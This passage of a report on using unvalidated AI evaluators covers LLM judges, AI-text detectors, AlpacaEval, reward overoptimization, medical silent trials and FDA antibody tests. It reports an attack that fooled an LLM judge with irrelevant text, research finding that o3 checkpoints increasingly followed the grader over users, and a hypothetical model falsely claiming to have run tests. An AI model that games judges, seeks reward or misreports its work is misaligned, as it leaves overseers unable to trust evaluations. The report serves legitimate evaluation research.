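LLM Reference shows that a table can both preserve and lose caveats. It tells readers to keep GDPval-AA separate from the percentages of OpenAI's GDPval. But it gives the range of scores as 1932.0 to 45.8, and the lower figure looks like a percentage. The entries for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 list both the evaluator and the confidence as "Not recorded".

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it sampled comparisons and moved the reference point again, to keep ratings stable as new models arrived. Version 2.1 then adopted a statistical model called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges of different quality. In its usual form,

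P(judge prefers i to j) = η · p + (1 − η) · (1 − p)

where p is the chance that submission i beats j according to their fitted strengths, and η is the judge's quality. A judge with an η of 1 follows the strengths faithfully, and one with an η of 0.5 is flipping a coin. According to Artificial Analysis, the company fits η to past GDPval-AA judgments. It can therefore detect a judge that is erratic or out of line with the others. It cannot detect a taste that all the judges share, for polished formatting, say, because such a taste would raise the fitted strengths of polished work. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, two language models likewise agreed with each other more than with people who had worked alone.

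GDPval-AA left the index with version 5.0, and by November the company published it only as a separate test. In its September announcement, the company stressed harder tasks and private test sets, which developers cannot train on, whereas GDPval's tasks are public. The change does not show that the company rejected AI judges, since the same three models that judge GDPval-AA also make the pairwise comparisons in AA-Briefcase, now the index's main test of office work. In version 5.0.1, language models do some of the grading in tests that make up 60% of the index. In some of these tests, the grading is much easier than comparing two business reports, as when a model checks a short answer against a known one.

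Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but considers it more useful than any other available comparison. It has also used human evidence to revise a legal benchmark that it runs with the software company Harvey. Harvey's studies found that invented facts were a primary reason experts preferred one answer over another, so the two companies changed the headline score to count a task as zero if the work contains a serious invention. Artificial Analysis also checked that benchmark's judges for bias toward their own developers' models and found little.

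GDPval-AA was only partly a case of silent promotion. The company openly added it to the index and announced most of the later changes. But it published no evidence of agreement with experts to justify the test's weight, and the test's name and wording gave it some of the trust that OpenAI's human graders had earned. OpenAI's experimental grader was not involved.

### Detectors of AI writing

OpenAI was also cautious about an earlier evaluator. In January 2023, two months after releasing ChatGPT, it published a classifier that estimated whether a text came from an AI. OpenAI reported that the tool labeled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written texts in its test set "likely AI-written". It called the tool unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and told people not to use it as the main basis for a decision.

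With these error rates, the tool's verdicts are of little use. In a class of 100 essays, 20 of them written by an AI, it would flag about five of the AI's essays and seven of the students'. Youden's J, which measures how well the flags distinguish AI essays from students' essays, is only 0.26 − 0.09 = 0.17. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, citing its low accuracy.

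In April 2023 Turnitin added an AI detector to the plagiarism software that many universities already used, and said that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents. Vanderbilt University disabled the detector that August. The university said Turnitin had switched it on with less than a day's notice and, at first, no way to turn it off, so scores appeared beside students' work before anyone at the university had decided to trust them. Vanderbilt also calculated that even a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false flags among the 75,000 papers its students submitted in 2022.

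An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of people. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labeled 61% of them AI-written, though they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The sample was small and the detectors were early ones, so the percentage is weak evidence about current products. The finding still shows why a low overall error rate doesn't establish that a detector is reliable for a particular student.

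Much of the harm comes from the threshold the software uses to turn a detector's probability into a flag. A teacher may treat the flag as an accusation, which the student has no good way to disprove. ABC News in Australia reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had investigated students over suspected AI use, sometimes relying on Turnitin's detector, and had stopped using the detector that March.

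Some universities have since turned detectors off, while others allow a flag as a reason to look further but not as proof. OpenAI recommended roughly the second policy for its own classifier in 2023. That policy works only if the teacher then judges the work independently of the flag, and the experiments on anchoring suggest that this is hard once the teacher has seen it.

### AlpacaEval's warning

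Developers can also use a partly validated evaluator for more than its validation covers. AlpacaEval, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, uses a language model to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. When its creators checked the GPT-4 judge against human annotators, it agreed with the majority of them on about 69% of comparisons, slightly more often than a single annotator did.

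AlpacaEval's developers recommended it as a cheap stand-in for human evaluation during development, but warned against using it instead of human evaluation for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model. They explained that its instructions might not represent demanding uses, that the judge model might score style above accuracy, and that the test did not measure risks.

AlpacaEval soon became a standard way to show that one model or training method was better than another. For example, the abstract of the 2024 paper that introduced the training method SimPO reports its improvement on AlpacaEval. This use is more consequential than debugging, but it isn't a release decision. Companies seldom explain release decisions publicly, so it is hard to know whether anyone ignored the literal warning.

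Wider use exposed weaknesses that had mattered less during development. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) showed that one model's win rate ranged from 23% to 64% depending on whether it was asked to be brief or wordy. The paper introduced a correction for length, which reduced this swing and brought the ranking closer to one based on votes by human users. Later that year, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng et al., 2024) reported that a program could reach a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% by answering every instruction with the same irrelevant text, which was designed to confuse the judge.

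The result shows that a judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers guarantees little once someone optimizes answers for that judge. Honest developers' scores may still have been right, since nobody would release such a program.

### Graders as training rewards

Reinforcement learning optimizes a model against a grader's scores. The model produces many answers, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose the grader wrongly rewards 1% of bad answers, and each of those contains a confident but invented citation. Training would make invented citations more common, and eventually they could appear in most of the answers. The grader's error rate on the original model would then be a poor guide to its error rate on the trained one.

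Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the general effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model, which scores answers, in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimized a language model against a small reward model, the small model's scores for its answers kept rising, but the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. A team that watched only the small model's scores would have missed the decline.

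Training may also change what a model aims for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

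The evidence comes from one run of one model, and safety training might have changed the result. It does not show that the graders in that run were bad. But if a model learns to do what it predicts the grader will reward, any difference between what the grader rewards and what its makers intended matters more, and nobody has measured that difference for an immature grader.

Developers usually train on a grader deliberately, so this step rarely goes unnoticed the way copying a number into a table does. But they can easily fail to ask whether a grader that was good enough for finding bugs is also good enough to use as a reward. A measure also stops being an independent check once a model has trained on it, as happened with users' ratings in OpenAI's sycophantic update.

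A team can reduce this danger by keeping one trusted measure out of the optimization. Patwardhan and colleagues did something like this on a small scale. To improve GPT-5's results, they rewrote its instructions and had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of its four attempts at a task. Human experts then graded the selected work. Their grades could have revealed if the judge had picked work that only a language model would rate highly.

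### How common is promotion?

These cases do not show that provisional scores usually become trusted ones. People write about evaluators that caused trouble, so anyone looking for scores that silently became trusted will find those first, while a grader that engineers used for a month and then deleted leaves no record.

The same histories also include several corrections. OpenAI withdrew its classifier. Dubois and colleagues, some of whom had built AlpacaEval, published the correction for length. Artificial Analysis replaced its single judge within about five months and later took GDPval-AA out of its index, whatever its reasons. MagicSchool has held back five graders that were not good enough.

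In the count by Yang and colleagues, 63% of the papers that used an AI judge did not report checking it against human judgments. This suggests that the conditions for provisional scores to become trusted are common, at least in research on text generation. The figure doesn't show how often that happens, because some of those researchers may have relied on checks by others, and a judge that its users trusted from the start was never provisional. To measure the rate, someone would have to list all the evaluators an organization introduced in a given year, record what each was for, and find out a year or two later who was using its scores and on what evidence.

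The known corrections also depended partly on information being public. Outsiders could test AlpacaEval because anyone could run it, and Mollick could object to GDPval-AA because the company disclosed that a language model was the judge. Outsiders can't check a score on a company's internal dashboard in this way. If provisional scores become trusted more often there, as seems likely, the published cases would overstate how often someone corrects this.

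## Rules for using tests that are not yet validated

Hospitals and medical regulators have long had to decide what to do with tests of unknown accuracy. Some hospitals first run new AI tools without showing doctors the output. But during the coronavirus pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell antibody tests that it had not reviewed.

### Silent trials in hospitals

In medicine, a silent run is called a silent trial. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a trial in which a fixed version of an AI tool processes patients' data as they arrive, and nobody treating the patients sees the result. STEP is software for running such trials on tools that read tissue images. It records the predictions, the eligible cases it found, the runs that failed and how long each run took. Timing matters because an accurate result is useless if it arrives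 after the doctor has decided.

Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent trials of medical AI in 16 countries. The trials varied widely in quality. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the review found no formal guidelines for running silent trials. Some trials used measures of no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the tool performed in the clinic.

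*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one such trial in unusual detail. The team had built a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one, was 0.90 on images held back from training. In the silent trial, on 523 new scans, the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney.

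The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and had more obstructions on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting the new ones brought the AUROC back to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans, where its AUROC reached 0.91.

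That is a real improvement, but the final model was still far from precise. At the chosen threshold, it caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46% of the others, so only about one flag in five would have been right. The 97% is also less certain than it looks, because the obstructed scans in the second trial came from just 28 children.

The reference standard in both trials was whether the child eventually had surgery. The clinical team made that decision without seeing the model's predictions, so the trials avoided the incorporation bias that spoiled the study of brain shunts.

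Doctors would soon have noticed a tool that flags every kidney, but smaller declines in performance are easy to overlook. *From prediction to practice* reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61. This may be partly because its most useful predictor, a blank "reason for appointment" field, had become much less common.

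Running a tool silently also keeps its output from changing the outcomes used to judge it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of how a successful model can appear to get worse once doctors act on its warnings. If a warning leads to treatment and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm. A grader can similarly lose precision when engineers fix the faults it catches best, because a larger share of its remaining flags will be false.

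However, a silent tool helps nobody during the trial. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that this complicates informed consent, since the system may hold back a warning that a doctor could have used. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a hospital study, treats hiding the output as a safety measure, because hidden output can't cause automation bias or delay anyone's care. Which consideration matters more depends on how good the tool is, which the trial is meant to find out.

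It would help to know how many tools go from a silent trial into use. In intensive care, *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* found that 25 of 1,263 studies (2%) integrated their model into clinical work. Most of those models never reached a silent trial, so the figure does not measure how often one leads to adoption.

Medicine does not consistently follow its own best practice either. HealthDay reports that only 2.5% of the 1,357 AI devices cleared for sale in the United States had links to registered prospective trials. AI developers can learn a good method from hospitals, but medicine's record does not prove that an industry will use that method without being required to.

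### Antibody tests sold without review

On March 16, 2020, the FDA allowed companies to sell coronavirus antibody tests without its review. These tests show whether someone has been infected in the past. Companies had to validate their own tests and notify the FDA. Test reports had to state that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that the result could not confirm or rule out a current infection. Only laboratories certified for complex work, and care sites covered by their certificates, could use the tests.

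The FDA had sensible reasons for allowing a provisional release of the antibody tests, with a written caveat and a restricted audience. Shah and Shuren explain in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that researchers needed the tests to estimate how far the virus had spread, and that nobody was supposed to diagnose patients with them.

Within two weeks, 37 manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, and by the end of April 164 had done so, according to Fierce Biotech. Some falsely claimed FDA approval, and some advertised their tests for diagnosis. The FDA also listed the tests on its website. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021), in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, argue that the listing gave unvalidated products "inappropriate legitimacy". Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it wrongly believed would detect current infections.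 The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%. Stephen Hahn of the FDA warned during these weeks that an inaccurate test can be worse than none, while the agency's policy kept such tests on sale.

Demand for the tests made things worse. Politicians hoped a positive result would show who was immune and could go back to work, but nobody yet knew whether a positive result meant immunity. MedTech Dive reports that two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, partly blamed government officials who promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

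On May 4 the FDA tightened the rule. Commercial manufacturers now had ten business days to apply for emergency authorization and submit their validation data, though they could keep selling while they waited. The FDA also set minimum accuracy levels, which West and colleagues give as 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the same as the evaluator in the earlier worked example. If 1% of people had been infected, only 15% of positive results from a test that just met those levels would be right.

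The National Cancer Institute began checking tests independently, with a panel of 30 blood samples that contained antibodies and 80 that did not. A panel that small cannot distinguish a specificity of 95% from one of 98%, but it can expose a test with a specificity of 20%, which would wrongly find antibodies in about 64 of the 80 negative samples. Laredo could have avoided its purchase with a check of this size. Similarly, checking an AI evaluator against a hundred trusted labels will usually expose a terrible one, even if it can't establish that a decent one is good enough.

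In February 2021, Shuren and Stenzel called the policy flawed and wrote that, knowing what they knew by then, "we would not have permitted serology [antibody] tests to be marketed without FDA review", according to excerpts printed in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*. By then the FDA had removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on a list that lets border officials stop their shipments. Shuren and Stenzel also wanted the government to build the capacity to check tests before the next outbreak. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be collecting expert-labeled transcripts before anyone writes the next grader.

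### The weeks without a working virus test

The FDA had good reason to fear delay in March 2020, because a strict rule on tests for the virus itself had just turned out badly. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's internal watchdog, the FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on February 4, and no other test had authorization until February 29. Within days of receiving the CDC test, public health laboratories reported that one of its components did not work. On February 21 the CDC told the FDA that only seven of these laboratories were using the test.

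In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, a Florida health official recalls hearing that the state could lose federal funding if it ran its own test. "So we sat on our hands," the official said, and Florida could not track the virus for almost a month.

The test that failed had been through review. The FDA later concluded that its design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the fault. Much of the damage came from having no alternative when the only approved test failed.

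On February 29 the FDA let qualified laboratories use their own virus tests before it had reviewed them. The FDA later said this put the laboratories "on the honor system", in an account reproduced in Friends of Cancer Research's *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*. Two weeks after the February decision, the FDA adopted a similar policy for antibody tests, with looser conditions.

| | Virus tests, from February 29 | Antibody tests, from March 16 |
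|---|---|---|
| Who could offer one | Laboratories qualified for complex work | Any developer |
| Deadline to apply for review | 15 business days | None until May |
| Take-up | 245 laboratories by May 11 | 164 commercial tests by the end of April |
| Problems found later | 82 of 125 laboratory applications had design or validation problems | Two thirds of the applications that the cancer institute checked lacked adequate performance data |
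| What usually followed | The FDA and the laboratory fixed the test while testing continued | The FDA removed many tests from its list |

About two thirds of the applications had problems for both virus and antibody tests, so greater care by the makers at the start does not explain why the virus tests did better. The laboratories mostly ran virus tests they had built themselves, and the FDA knew who they were and had their data within weeks. The antibody tests went to buyers who had not made them and often could not judge them, and Fierce Biotech reports that some of the sellers had not made them either.

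This comparison has limits. The two shares measure different kinds of problem, and political pressure for antibody tests was unusually strong. Much of the evidence comes from FDA officials judging their own decisions, and the Inspector General did not verify the data the FDA supplied. Nobody has counted the people whom faulty virus tests misled, or the infections that spread while there was no test. Still, the comparison suggests that an early release does less damage when users understand the tool and a review date is already fixed.

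### What the law requires of AI evaluators

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education.

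This is binding law, but it covers only particular uses. Software that grades students counts as high-risk, while a grader that an AI company uses to test its own chatbot generally does not. Article 55 is closer to the chatbot case because it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. Neither article sets a maximum error rate for graders.

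Awareness alone is also a weak safeguard, as Skitka's experiments showed. A provider could meet the duty by giving a good warning and still leave users about as easily misled as before.

In the United States, the main federal guidance on managing AI risk is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. This voluntary framework advises organizations to assess and document how well their own testing methods work, which would include any AI grader they use.

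Company policies fall between law and advice. Anthropic's provisional safeguards followed from its own policy, and OpenAI promised that worrying signals could block a launch. Such commitments can be more specific than any law, but companies can change their own.

Medical guidance on silent trials is also still advisory. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence about how AI tools perform a major gap. McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory before a hospital adopts a tool.

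### The possible answers compared

Graduated permission is a sixth answer, in addition to the five at the start of this report. It allows some uses of an immature evaluator and sets conditions for adding more.

| Answer | What it gains | Danger it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban until validated | Nobody acts on a wrong score | People use the tool anyway and keep no record | Any faults that only this tool would have found |
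| Silent run | Clean labels and a trial under real conditions | Real faults sit unread in a log | Labeling time, with no benefit yet |
| Restricted group | Early warnings for people who know the tool's failings | The group trusts the tool too much, or its scores leak | Members can no longer label those cases blind |
| Everyone, marked provisional | The widest early warning | Readers follow wrong scores, and the caveat gets lost | False alarms for everyone, and few people left who can label blind |
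| Unrestricted use | Speed | Wrong scores decide releases or training | Little at first, possibly a great deal later |
| Graduated permission | Most of the early warnings, and clean labels | People ignore the terms | Paperwork, and someone's time to enforce it |

A team can easily combine a silent run with a restricted group by hiding the scores on a random set of cases and reading the flags on the rest. A graduated permission formalizes this arrangement.

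### The parts of a graduated permission

**The permission lists what people may do with the output, and all other uses are forbidden.** For a new grader, the list might contain only "find transcripts for a person to read". It would also be sensible to let the output justify more caution but never less, since nobody has measured what share of real problems the grader catches. The FDA also named the permitted uses of antibody tests, but sellers ignored them, so someone has to check that people follow the list.

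**Provisional permission should expire on a set date** unless someone renews it with new evidence. Without a date, the easiest course is to keep using the tool without ever deciding whether to trust it. For seven weeks, makers of antibody tests had no deadline, and by early May only 12 of the many tests on the market had authorization.

One rule is to show readers the flagged transcript and the passage that caused the flag, but no score or overall rate. Readers then have to judge the evidence themselves and have no number to copy into a table. The AAAI conference similarly left scores out of its AI reviews.

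The team draws a **blind-labeled sample** at random before anyone sees the output. This sample is the only part of the permission that produces evidence about the evaluator's sensitivity, so there would be no grounds for renewing the permission without it.

**A record of recipients.** The team logs every person and program that receives the output, so that the evaluator's owners know whom to tell if it turns out to be faulty. West and colleagues note that the FDA stopped sales of inaccurate antibody tests but did not recall those already sold. However, HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Work with the Tri-Agency Task Force for Emergency Diagnostics* reports that the CDC used its channel to laboratories to warn them against using tests that no longer met the requirements.

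**A named person decides whether to promote the test.** Only this person may add a use to the list, and only if the test meets criteria written down beforehand. In *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the clinical team decides when a silent model has met its criteria. That is better than leaving the decision to the model's builders, who may favor their own work. Kwong and colleagues' clinical experts chose a target of 90% sensitivity because missing an obstructed kidney would be especially harmful.

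**Revalidation after a change.** *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that a system's owners consider revalidating it when its model, prompt or instructions change. For an AI grader, these changes must include vendor upgrades, like the one that disrupted MagicSchool's factual-accuracy grader. A simple way to enforce the rule is to follow STEP, which stores the model's name and version with every run and treats a new version as a new test, so old and new results do not mix. This works only if the vendor discloses version changes.

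The application for permission also has to be short, or people will avoid applying. A laboratory seeking full FDA approval typically submits about 1,000 pages. The emergency form cut that to about 40. One page is probably enough for an internal grader.

The rules should also stay fairly stable. Of 237 test developers who answered the Inspector General's survey, 65% found it at least somewhat challenging to adapt to the FDA's changing requirements. Some had to repeat experiments because the rules changed while they waited for review.

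### A deception grader two weeks before a release

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in two weeks. An engineer has just written a grader that looks for deception, such as a model claiming to have run tests that it never ran. The grader flags 60 of 5,000 test transcripts from the new model and 20 of 5,000 from the old one. Nobody has measured the grader's error rates. Reading a transcript takes ten minutes. Although nobody knows it, 50 of the new model's transcripts are deceptive, and the grader has flagged 25 of those.

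If unvalidated tests are banned, nobody reads the 60 transcripts. The company relies on its existing tests, which may not measure deception, just as OpenAI's did not measure sycophancy. It may well release the model without knowing about any of the 50 cases.

In a silent run, two reviewers each spend about four working days labeling 400 random transcripts blind. If 1% of transcripts are deceptive, they can expect to find about four, which is useful but far too few to measure the grader's sensitivity. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length of a silent trial depends partly on how common the outcome is. At a 1% rate, the trial would need months rather than days. Meanwhile, the 25 correct flags stay hidden until after the release.

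If only a restricted group sees the output, the engineer and a colleague can read all 60 flagged transcripts in about ten hours. They confirm 25 and take those to the people deciding on the release, who then have real examples to fix or weigh in their decision. The engineer can use the 35 false flags to improve the grader. The risk is that the engineer and colleague will also claim in their summary that the new model is "three times as deceptive as the old one", which they have no evidence for.

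If everyone sees the score with a label, the release committee reads "deception: 1.2%, up from 0.4% (provisional)". The score may have risen because the new model writes longer reports and the grader tends to flag long reports. If the grader's specificity on the new model's transcripts is 98.8%, it would flag about 60 of them, or 1.2%, even if the model never deceived anyone. The committee can't tell from the score whether this happened. If the grader had flagged only five transcripts, the committee would have seen a reassuring score with the same label and might have dropped a planned human review.

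Unrestricted use could mean a rule that blocks any model above 1%. The rule would stop this release, which might be the right result, but it would also stop an honest model that writes long reports. The developers could then get their next model past the rule by training the model to write less.

On the first day of a graduated permission, the head of safety testing might approve the grader for six weeks, but only for finding transcripts to read. Before anyone opened the flagged transcripts, the team would set aside 400 random transcripts for two reviewers who had not seen the grader's output. About five of the 60 flagged transcripts would fall into that sample. The engineer and a colleague would read the other 55 in about nine hours and confirm around 23. The committee would see those transcripts and could treat their number as a minimum, but it would not get a rate or a comparison with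 the old model.

The reviewers find four deceptive transcripts in their sample, two of which the grader had flagged. With so few cases, the grader's sensitivity could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Its results therefore can't support a claim that a model is honest, which the permission didn't allow anyway. The committee has learned of about 25 real cases before the release, and the labeling has taken about as much time as the silent run. After six weeks, the head of safety testing has to review the labels collected so far and decide whether to renew the permission.

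### When nobody can enforce the caveats

The graduated permission in this example works because everyone involved has the same employer, who can restrict access to the scores and check who reads them. Companies that sell graders to outside customers and people who publish leaderboards don't have that control.

The antibody tests are the best argument for a ban in such cases. The FDA had attached the caveats, restricted who could use the tests and required the makers to validate them. It also had legal powers that few AI organizations have. Sellers still dropped the caveats, and buyers misunderstood what they were buying. Shuren and Stenzel concluded that they should not have allowed the sales even within those limits.

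A ban is also easier to enforce than a label advising how much weight to give a score. Anyone can see whether a banned score appears in an advertisement, but it is much harder to tell whether a manager gave a permitted score more weight than the label advised.

One reply is that a ban leads people to use the tool without recording it. An engineer can write a grader in an afternoon and run it on a private copy of the transcripts. Under a ban, the engineer may do this anyway and tell a colleague that the new model looks worse. The score then still influences people, but there is no blind sample and no list of who has heard it.

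This is plausible, but the medical record only partly supports it. Florida obeyed in February 2020, when breaking the rule could have cost the state its funding. Some makers of antibody tests did not, and the FDA issued import alerts for nearly 80 inappropriately marketed products. A grader is easier to hide than either kind of test because it needs no laboratory or shipment.

A strict rule can also discourage validation. In February 2020, some laboratories told the FDA that they might not develop a virus test, because they thought the evidence required for emergency authorization was too burdensome. Others did not know that they could apply. If an engineer may not run a grader until someone has validated it, and nobody assigns experts to validate it, the grader will probably stay unvalidated.

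Both arguments are much weaker if the ban covers the use of the output instead of the tool itself. A company could let its engineers run any grader they like, as long as they register it, and forbid anyone to cite an unvalidated score in a release decision, a public claim or an accusation against a person. Those uses leave documents that an auditor can read. The rule would not stop people from discussing scores informally, but engineers would have less reason to hide their graders.
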